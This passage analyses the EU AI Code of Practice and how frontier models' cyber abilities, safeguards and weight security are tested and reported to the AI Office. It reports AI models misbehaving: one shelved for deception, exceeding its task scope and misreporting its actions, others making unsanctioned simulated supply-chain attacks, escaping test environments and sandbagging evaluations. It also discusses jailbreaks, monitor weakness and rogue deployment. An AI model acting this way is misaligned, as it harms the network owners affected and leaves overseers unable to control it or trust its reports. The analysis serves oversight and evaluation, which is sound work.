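The Code also permits a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider submits an interim report without delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls this a 15-day extension, but 15 business days are normally three weeks. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any changes the model makes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique that others could copy. It need not contain the test results, the description of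 the safeguards or the external evaluators' reports. Customers could therefore be using a model with strong hacking abilities for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence behind the decision to release it. By then, it would be too late to limit who has a copy of an open-weight model.

The provider must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's argument, such as an incident or a large gain in ability. If the provider plans a change that would do this, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The AI Office normally gets access to an update within five business days of the update's approval, but the provider can use the 15-day delay here too. A provider must also submit an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it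 within a month.

The public may see much less, because providers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticised this because it limits how closely outsiders can examine the companies' practices.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

The Code requires less of a provider when its model is no more dangerous than one that already has an acceptable record. The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for the reduced requirements on cyber offence but not on manipulation.

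The provider first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or one that has been through the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The provider must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the model is the provider's own, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if the provider foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher on quick tests of general and risk-specific ability, and the provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. Small gains in capability do not count if they leave the risk materially unchanged.

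A provider with a qualifying model does not have to bring in external evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider also does not have to provide the six-monthly updates. The provider must still assess the model before release, send the AI Office a Model Report, and justify in it the comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

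This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A model that is much better at hacking than its predecessors should fail the comparison. But the allowance for small gains is a weakness, because a newly assessed model can serve as the reference for the next one. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, the final model could be considerably more dangerous than the first without any single step looking material.

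### Who has signed, and what the others must show

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code would hold back innovation and accusing Europe of "heading down the wrong path" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

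A company that has not signed the Code is still subject to Article 55. According to the European Commission, it has to show compliance by other adequate means, report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code.

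Although Meta refused to sign the Code, the Commission will still use it as a point of comparison. Meta is, however, free from the Code's detailed timetable. The Act includes neither a framework due four weeks after notification nor a Model Report due at release, so a non-signatory can argue that a different procedure on different dates is adequate.

### The criteria that providers set for themselves

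A rival of the invented company could get the same result, 5 attacks out of 40, and still sell its model to everyone if its framework started tier 3 at 40% and the margin at 30%. The Code requires both companies to justify their criteria but gives the AI Office no common scale for comparing them.

CSET pointed out that providers have to define their tiers in advance, which it thought would keep them from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. This helps, but the Code lets a provider update its framework and does not forbid moving a tier after the results are in. The provider would have to record the change and the reasons for it in a changelog and show the AI Office the new version within five business days. A regulator that reads the changelog can spot a revision made to suit the results, but the public might never hear of it.

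Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the companies define, and that value judgements are treated as technical details. One of her examples comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI reports its tests of the model. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible but points out that it is a choice about which kind of error to prefer.

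Such a choice can change the score substantially. If the invented model had refused to attack 6 of the 40 systems, counting refusals as successes would raise its score from 12.5% to 27.5%, well into tier 3 even without a safety margin. Leaving the refusals out would give 5 out of 34, or about 15%.

Her second example is harder to defend as a question of method. OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become more difficult and less reliable, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment (its disposition to behave as intended). Better tests could measure how much monitoring had deteriorated, but they could not determine how much deterioration is acceptable.

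Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points where such judgements arise. Providers would have to classify each decision under it and give their reasons, so that the AI Office could compare companies and question the outliers. She does not want the regulator to prescribe the decisions. She concedes that fixed safety standards may be the wrong goal when the technology changes so fast.

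The Code's drafters had similar reasons for allowing flexibility. The recitals describe ensuring the safety of these models as an "evolving challenge". They state that effort should be proportionate to the risk, and that new methods should be recognised if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A fixed pass mark on a particular hacking test would soon become outdated, and companies could train their models to stay just below it. It could also penalise a firm with a more dangerous model but much better control over who uses it.

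These are good reasons to leave the choice of tests and safeguards open, but less convincing reasons to let each company choose how much risk to impose on hospitals and power grids that never agreed to it. Public disclosure would make a lax risk limit easier to see but wouldn't stop a company from keeping it, so the AI Office would still have to decide which justifications to reject. Even OpenAI, a leading signatory, now sees a case for common rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards.

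### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's own criteria can stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model would also go beyond its task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested how well it kept to the authorised scope of a task and how well it reported the actions it had taken.

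Under the Code, these failings relate more to loss of control than to cyber offence. They still matter for security because a customer who lets an agent work on its network needs the agent to stay within its instructions and report truthfully what it did.

The case shows that a large developer gave up a planned launch because of its own test results, but it is poor evidence that EU law works. Jain attributed the decision to OpenAI's own bar for safety and did not suggest that the AI Office had asked for it. The decision is consistent with the Code, since OpenAI, as a signatory, had committed to releasing only models whose systemic risks it found acceptable. But a company with no duties in the EU could have made the same decision to protect its customers or its reputation. The comparison with a predecessor also differs from the Code's test, because a model's risks can be acceptable or unacceptable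 whether it is better or worse than the last one.

A company may keep using a model internally after cancelling its launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external release. The Code's rule on acceptable risk covers internal use, but a provider must submit a Model Report only when it places the model on the market. OpenAI therefore need not send the AI Office a Model Report on the version of GPT-6.1 Astra it judged unfit to sell, unless its internal use of the model counts as placing it on the market.

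## How a model's cyber abilities and protections are tested

The invented company's decision to sell its model only to vetted security firms depended on one result, 5 successful attacks on 40 test systems. Another test might have given a very different figure. The Code of Practice lets the provider choose the method. According to the Future of Life Institute, the methods named in the Code range from written questions and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scores) to simulations and experiments with human participants. Cheap tests cover many skills quickly but are little like a real attack, so developers usually combine several kinds.

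### Questions and isolated challenges

The cheapest test is a set of questions about security, often multiple choice, which a computer can mark within minutes. It measures what a model knows, so a high score does not show that the model can carry out an attack. The questions and answers may also have been in the model's training data. A low score is not very reassuring if the model can look things up online. Question sets are most useful as quick checks during training, to help the provider notice early that an ability is growing.

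In an isolated hacking challenge, testers give the model a small prepared target, such as a program or website with a flaw, and the model typically has to exploit the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. A computer can check the text, so nobody has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its suite of such tasks into four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone like a data analyst, who has technical skills but knows little about security. AISI found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half of them by 2025. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require a person with more than ten years of experience.

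Many of these challenges have since become too easy for the best models. Anthropic's Mythos was the first to complete every task in the Cybench challenge set, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If the leading models all score close to the maximum, a test cannot show which of them is more dangerous. The research group Epoch AI gives this as one reason for the confusion over how good Mythos Preview was. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but both scored near the maximum on older tests, and the gap only became clear on harder ones.

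Even a difficult challenge leaves out much of an attacker's work. The target is known to have a flaw, and the model does not have to cross a network or avoid detection. A model can also fail for a trivial reason, such as a tool that does not work in the test environment.

### Measuring ability by the length of the task

To track progress over time, AISI estimates the length of task that a model would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. The institute timed experts on more than a third of its isolated challenges and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length from the model's success rates across the whole suite. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, though the model itself may be faster or slower than an expert.

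In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

By then the suite was close to the limit of what it could measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. With so few failures, AISI cannot estimate where the models' reliability would start to drop.

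The growth rate is more reliable than any single task length. AISI's pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In that study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of about three hours with a 50% success rate. That length is not comparable with an AISI figure for 80% success, because a lower success rate gives a longer task length for the same model.

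### Finding and fixing flaws in real software

Some tests use software that people run in practice instead of a prepared target. Evaluators can ask a model to exploit a known flaw, search for new ones or repair what it finds. To check a repair, they apply the model's patch, repeat the attack and make sure the program still works.

Anthropic lists four such tests in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including these four. Across Anthropic's internal tests, the two new models matched or exceeded Mythos 5, making them the strongest in cybersecurity that the company had released. Such a ranking helps evaluators decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than its predecessor, but it does not establish how much damage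 either could do.

OpenAI has published absolute figures for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that it tuned for security work and released to approved customers in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises them. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same supporting software. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity.

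With known flaws, as in the Linux test, testers can calculate a success rate, but the model's training data may include descriptions of the flaws and their fixes. A model cannot have memorised the unknown flaws in Firefox, but nobody knows how many there are, so the figure of 81 cannot be converted into a success rate. A search that found none could mean either that the software was sound or that the model searched badly. Mozilla's classification matters because Mozilla did not develop the model.

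The security company Irregular ran an outside test of GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI. The test has 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty, which leaves room to measure stronger models later. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). A difference this large across so many challenges is very unlikely to be luck. However, an exploit for one program is only part of an attack on an organisation, which may have other defences.

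### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. The model has to explore the network, plan the attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. Testers can count complete attacks and also record how far each attempt got.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

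AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts reviewed the security of its design, and AISI did not plant a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results. The models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled.

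Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before.

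Building a network is different work from breaking into it, so those five hours are not directly comparable with the five months AISI had spent on the range, although some coverage compared them. AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it.

The results don't show whether the models would have escaped detection, because Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so it offers attackers fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore strong evidence of how well the models can move through a network,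 but much weaker evidence of how well they can break in from outside. AISI plans separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start with a foothold.

A failure on a range also does not show that a model is harmless. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. It described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" even for the models that succeeded.

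### Studies of how much a model helps people

An uplift study measures how much a model helps a person, rather than what it can do alone on a cyber range. Researchers randomly divide volunteers with similar skills into two groups and give both the same tasks on simulated targets. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference in success or speed between the groups. The Code lists uplift studies among its evaluation methods.

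Uplift studies are expensive because they need many people for days at a time, and results from small groups are uncertain. Suppose 8 of 20 volunteers succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it. The model seems to double the success rate, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time if the model made no difference. A study that finds no uplift may have recruited people who did not know how to use the model well. A large uplift among students in a laboratory may not carry over to professional criminals, who have more patience and better tools.

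Uplift studies have become less central for cyberattacks because models can now act autonomously. When a model can complete an attack on its own for $168, researchers hardly need a trial to show that it would help a beginner who had access to it without safeguards. These studies are more informative about weaker models, or about what an expert and a model can do together that neither could do alone.

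### How much the setup matters

The same model can do badly or well on the same test depending on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability. They can improve the instructions, provide tools, let the model process more text, give it repeated attempts or train it further on similar tasks. Much depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it run commands, see the results and keep notes.

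AISI limits elicitation when it measures task lengths. Each model uses a simple scaffold and may process only 2.5 million tokens per task. The low token limit keeps results comparable from year to year, and without it the best models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a length. But the limit also means that the published lengths underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the model. On cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably still improve with more.

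The test setup can decide a model's risk tier. Suppose the invented company had used a simpler scaffold and seen 3 successful attacks on its 40 test systems instead of 5. The score would have been 7.5%, below its framework's 10% threshold for tier 3. The model would have stayed in tier 2, although its real ability was the same.

Testers should keep conditions the same when comparing models, but to find out whether a model is safe to release, they need the conditions that bring out its strongest abilities, because attackers will not limit themselves to the standard setup. The Code takes this second approach and also expects providers to test with the tools that customers are likely to connect. Evaluation teams should get at least 20 business days for most tasks and, where appropriate, a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide its abilities.

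Poor elicitation usually makes a model look safer than it is, which benefits a provider that wants to launch. More effort does not fully solve this, since a model might deliberately perform below its ability. Results also depend on which version is tested. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete Cooling Tower, but a later version did, although Anthropic had not released a new model in between. A provider that keeps training a model after testing it needs to test it again before release.

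### What a number of attempts can show

Models do not give the same answer every time, so one attempt is weak evidence of how often they succeed. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose testers make 20 attempts and the model fails every time. They want the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, so they look for the p at which 20 failures would have a 5% chance:

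(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. Even a much lower rate would be useful to an attacker. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts | Highest success rate still possible if all fail (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% |
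|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | over 99.9% |

Testers would need 299 failures in a row to exclude a success rate above 1%. At $168 a run, that would cost about $50,000. A large AI company can easily afford this for one range, but the cost adds up over many ranges and versions. An attacker would pay about $3,400 for 20 runs. The attacker's attempts are not independent, because a hospital that notices a failed attack may improve its defences, although a gang can move on to another hospital.

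The calculation also works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on Zero Energy, so we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate there is at least 78%. That applies only to Zero Energy as AISI had set it up, with the extra access in every run. A hundred more runs would make the estimate more precise, but testers would need more networks to learn how the model does on a different one. Testing on 40 different systems can therefore be more informative than 40 runs on one.

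Small samples also make it hard to rank models. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally able, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 37% of the time.

It is much easier to prove that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a single verified success shows the ability, while failures only lower the highest success rate the model could still have. OpenAI handled this uncertainty sensibly in August by announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, almost four weeks before it confirmed them.

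### Testing the safeguards against misuse

Once testers know what a model can do without safeguards, they have to find out how much of that users can still access when the safeguards are in place. The Code requires providers to test whether the safeguards work as intended, whether someone can get around them and whether they might become less effective over time.

The basic method is to act as an attacker and try jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model ignores its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for static jailbreaks and for those that develop over several turns of a conversation. A fixed set of known jailbreaks is cheap to rerun after every change to the model, but the provider can train the model against them. A skilled person who changes tactics after each refusal is more like a real attacker but costs much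 more.

A filter with a high blocking rate can still be beaten by repeated attempts. If it stops 95% of disguised requests, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider also suspends an account after three blocked requests, each account has only about a 14% chance of success, and the attacker needs seven accounts to make 20 attempts. This makes the attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice, even though the filter itself hasn't improved. Testers should therefore examine the whole service as customers will receive it, including how quickly staff respond to a warning.

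Getting one forbidden answer is also much easier than completing an attack with dozens of steps. The most convincing test repeats a capability test with all the safeguards on and compares the results. If a model solves a cyber range in 12 out of 12 runs without safeguards and in none of 12 with them, the safeguards clearly had an effect, although 12 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 22%. AISI's published results for Zero Energy cover only a pre-release version tested with the safeguards off. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want broader access.

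Providers may need several of these comparisons for one model. OpenAI has a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users. Anthropic launched the same underlying model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with stricter cyber safeguards on Fable. One set of capability tests can cover both versions, but testing the strict safeguards doesn't show how well the permissive ones work. Testers also need to measure wrongly blocked requests, because a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly against attackers but be useless to defenders. A defender looking for flaws in her own network asks many of the same questions as an intruder.

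Most of this testing matters little for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. The relevant test measures how much skill and computation removing them takes, and the provider should assume that some attackers will have enough of both.

Some safeguards must also stop harmful actions that nobody requested, as the summer's escapes from test environments showed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test for such actions before the model's release. AISI asked the model to complete a cyber evaluation and observed whether it attacked targets outside the task. Other language models simulated the results of its actions, so no real system was at risk, and AISI switched off the filters to see what the model would attempt without them. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The test measures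 the model's inclination to attack, but only if the model behaves in a simulation as it would on a real network. Because the filters were off, the test also doesn't show how many of the attacks they would have stopped.

### Checking the protection of the weights

To find out whether someone could steal a model, a security review has to examine the company's machines, buildings and staff. Questioning the model cannot show this, because the same weights can be safe in one data centre and exposed in another. Reviewers compare their findings with the "security goal", the Code's term for the provider's statement of which attackers it intends to stop.

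The Code lists measures that a reviewer can check one by one. The provider must keep a register of every place where it stores the model's weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and restrict physical access. It must vet anyone with access and review their permissions at least every six months. It may depart from most of the listed measures only if it can show that its alternative gives equivalent protection. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model) for Astra. These measures are similar to the Code's. A reviewer would also want to know who holds the encryption keys.

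At the invented company, a reviewer might start with the register of copies, then search the company's storage for unlisted ones. Next, the reviewer could pick 20 employees with access and ask for proof of their background checks and latest permission reviews. A reviewer can also calculate the effect of some controls. The model's 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. Through a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second, a thief could copy them in a little over nine days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take two and a half years, giving the security team far more time to notice.

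This work is much closer to an audit than to a model test. The reviewer examines documents, settings and logs, conducts interviews, and lists missing or weak controls. The review produces no score to compare across companies and involves no elicitation that could be improved. A finding can also go out of date without any change to the model, for example when an administrator leaves and keeps a working password.

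Part of the review does resemble a test, because the Code calls for providers to hire or assemble teams that try to break into their networks and facilities, and to test their protection against insiders. But a company can stage only a few such exercises. By the calculation above, if one break-in attempt fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 95%. A team with two weeks and a modest budget is also much weaker than the attackers the Code is meant to guard against. Reviewers therefore have to rely mainly on checking whether the controls exist and work. If the team does get in, the company learns more from the route it took than from any success rate.

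Model testing and security review overlap when a model might copy out its own weights, which the Code counts as an insider threat and requires isolation to prevent. A reviewer can inspect the test environment's isolation, but how strong it needs to be depends on how good the model is at breaking out. The security goal should therefore take capability results into account, and a model that solves Zero Energy every time needs stronger isolation than one that never does.

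The Code normally requires a provider to bring in independent evaluators for the model, but it requires independent security reviewers only if the provider's own staff lack the necessary expertise.

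## External evaluators and the planned EU evaluation capacity

The AI Act does not oblige providers to let outsiders test their models. The European Commission's Action Plan says only that the Act highlights third-party evaluation "as appropriate". The Code of Practice has a firmer rule, but it applies only to companies that signed the Code. Meta did not sign, so it can argue that its own tests are enough.

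### When a provider needs an external evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the Code (European Commission, 2025) requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff. This rule applies to each systemic risk separately, so the invented company needs evaluators who understand hacking and people who can test for the Code's other three mandatory risks, such as manipulation. It can hire several organisations or one that has all the skills.

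The Code makes an exception for similarly safe or safer models, and another for a provider that searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. Its example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A provider that finds nobody can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The invented company could do this by treating tier 3 as reached at 8% instead of 10%.

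The search has to start early because a call of 20 business days takes about four weeks, and the Code considers at least another 20 business days of testing appropriate in most cases. If the invented company opened its call on 29 June, the day training finished, it could not release the model before late August, even if it signed a contract on the day the call closed. If it opened the call in May, the testers could finish by the end of July.

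The exception for unsuccessful searches is open to abuse because the provider sets the terms. Good evaluators may decline because the access is too shallow or the contract too restrictive, and the provider could then report that it had found no one. The provider has to justify its use of the exception in the Model Report. The AI Office would learn more if it also asked for the terms that evaluators had turned down.

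### How the findings reach the AI Office

Under Measure 7.4, the provider's Model Report includes any available reports from the external evaluators, and from outside security reviewers if the provider used them. The provider also explains why it chose these evaluators. Elsewhere in the Model Report, it describes whether and how their input influenced the decision to release the model.

The evaluators control the publication of their findings, and a provider can pass on a report without endorsing it. A critical report can therefore reach the regulator even if the provider disagrees with all of it.

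The AI Office also needs to know the conditions the evaluators worked under. The provider can describe the access and resources it gave them, or have the evaluators report this to the AI Office directly. The second option is better, because a provider has an interest in making a hurried test sound thorough.

The word "available" is a weak point because Measure 7.4 does not require the evaluators to write a report. If a report exists, the provider has to pass it on only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A provider can waive its own right to confidentiality but not the evaluator's. A foreign government body that tested the model, for instance, might not want EU authorities to receive the details of a dangerous finding.

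### What evaluators need to see

Evaluators distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds information that customers do not normally get, such as the probability of each word or the reasoning the model writes before it answers. White-box access also includes the model's weights, its activations (the values it computes while processing a request) and its gradients, which show how a change in the weights would change the output.

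The Code requires "adequate" access without prescribing a particular form. It lists access to activations, gradients, probabilities and written reasoning as potentially appropriate, as well as access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. External evaluators and the provider's own testers are entitled to adequate resources under the same appendix.

For a hacking test, evaluators most need the version of the model without safeguards. The model's written reasoning can show whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool was broken, and sometimes whether it noticed that it was being tested. Documents are also important, especially those on the training data, which help evaluators detect memorised solutions.

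Evaluators also need computing power, staff and engineering help. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, ten attempts on each of the invented company's 40 test systems would cost about $67,000, and the evaluator would have to spend that again for each substantially changed version.

Deep access increases the risk of leaks, because every outsider with a copy of an unsafeguarded model could leak it. The Code lets providers take security measures for the evaluation and still requires them to protect the weights against insiders. A provider could ask evaluators to work on the provider's machines, but it might then be able to watch the tests and train the model to pass them. The Code therefore forbids providers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Without records, though, a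 provider would find it harder to notice an evaluator misusing the model, so the two sides have to agree on some logging in advance.

External evaluators have often had much less access. In April 2025, METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model with two warnings, quoted in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that METR could not rule out that o3 had deliberately underperformed. METR also had limited access to information that was important for interpreting the results. Uuk concludes that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. According to academic work he cites, external evaluators typically get only black-box access.

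Both warnings matter mainly when a model fails a test, since passing shows that it has the ability. Even an evaluator who can read the model's reasoning might miss sandbagging in a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor reliably.

### Closer access at Anthropic

Some evaluators now have much more access than METR had to o3. From February to March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or control.

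In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine the unpublished information and publish reasoned conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and has had early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer.

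Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is important for a regulator because a judgement based on weeks inside one company is hard for anyone else to check or to compare with a judgement about another company.

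#### The review of 20 October

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to under older, stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic had good reason to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the company's case into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would have difficulty doing serious harm unnoticed. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows of would probably do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know of is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

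METR also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Good safeguards that kept the risk low might also keep it low for the next model. But if the risk was low because the models had limited abilities, the argument for low risk gets weaker with each more capable model, and the company needs better evidence about its safeguards before that argument no longer holds.

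Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models to check whether the report was accurate. They described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

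The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under the Code, the AI Office should be better informed than readers of the public report, because it receives a nearly unredacted Model Report.

#### The reviews of 5 November

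Two weeks later METR published two documents based on much deeper access. Both concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research. Under the Code, this is relevant to loss of control if models create or improve other models autonomously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

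The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of this kind of access. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

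Outsiders thus have to take much of the reasoning on trust, even though METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. If METR had written the assessment for a Model Report, the AI Office could in principle have received the full version and formed its own view, as long as METR's confidentiality obligations allowed it.

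These reviews are the best recent evidence of what evaluators can learn inside a company and how much they can tell the public. None of them tested how well a model can attack a network, so the Code would still require a separate external evaluation of cyber offence.

### Who counts as qualified and independent

Appendix 3.5 lists three qualifications for an external evaluator. The evaluator must have expertise in the risk as well as skill and experience in testing models, have proper information security, and have agreed to protect commercial secrets if it sees any. None of these concerns financial or personal ties, so a firm that earned all its income from one AI company could meet them.

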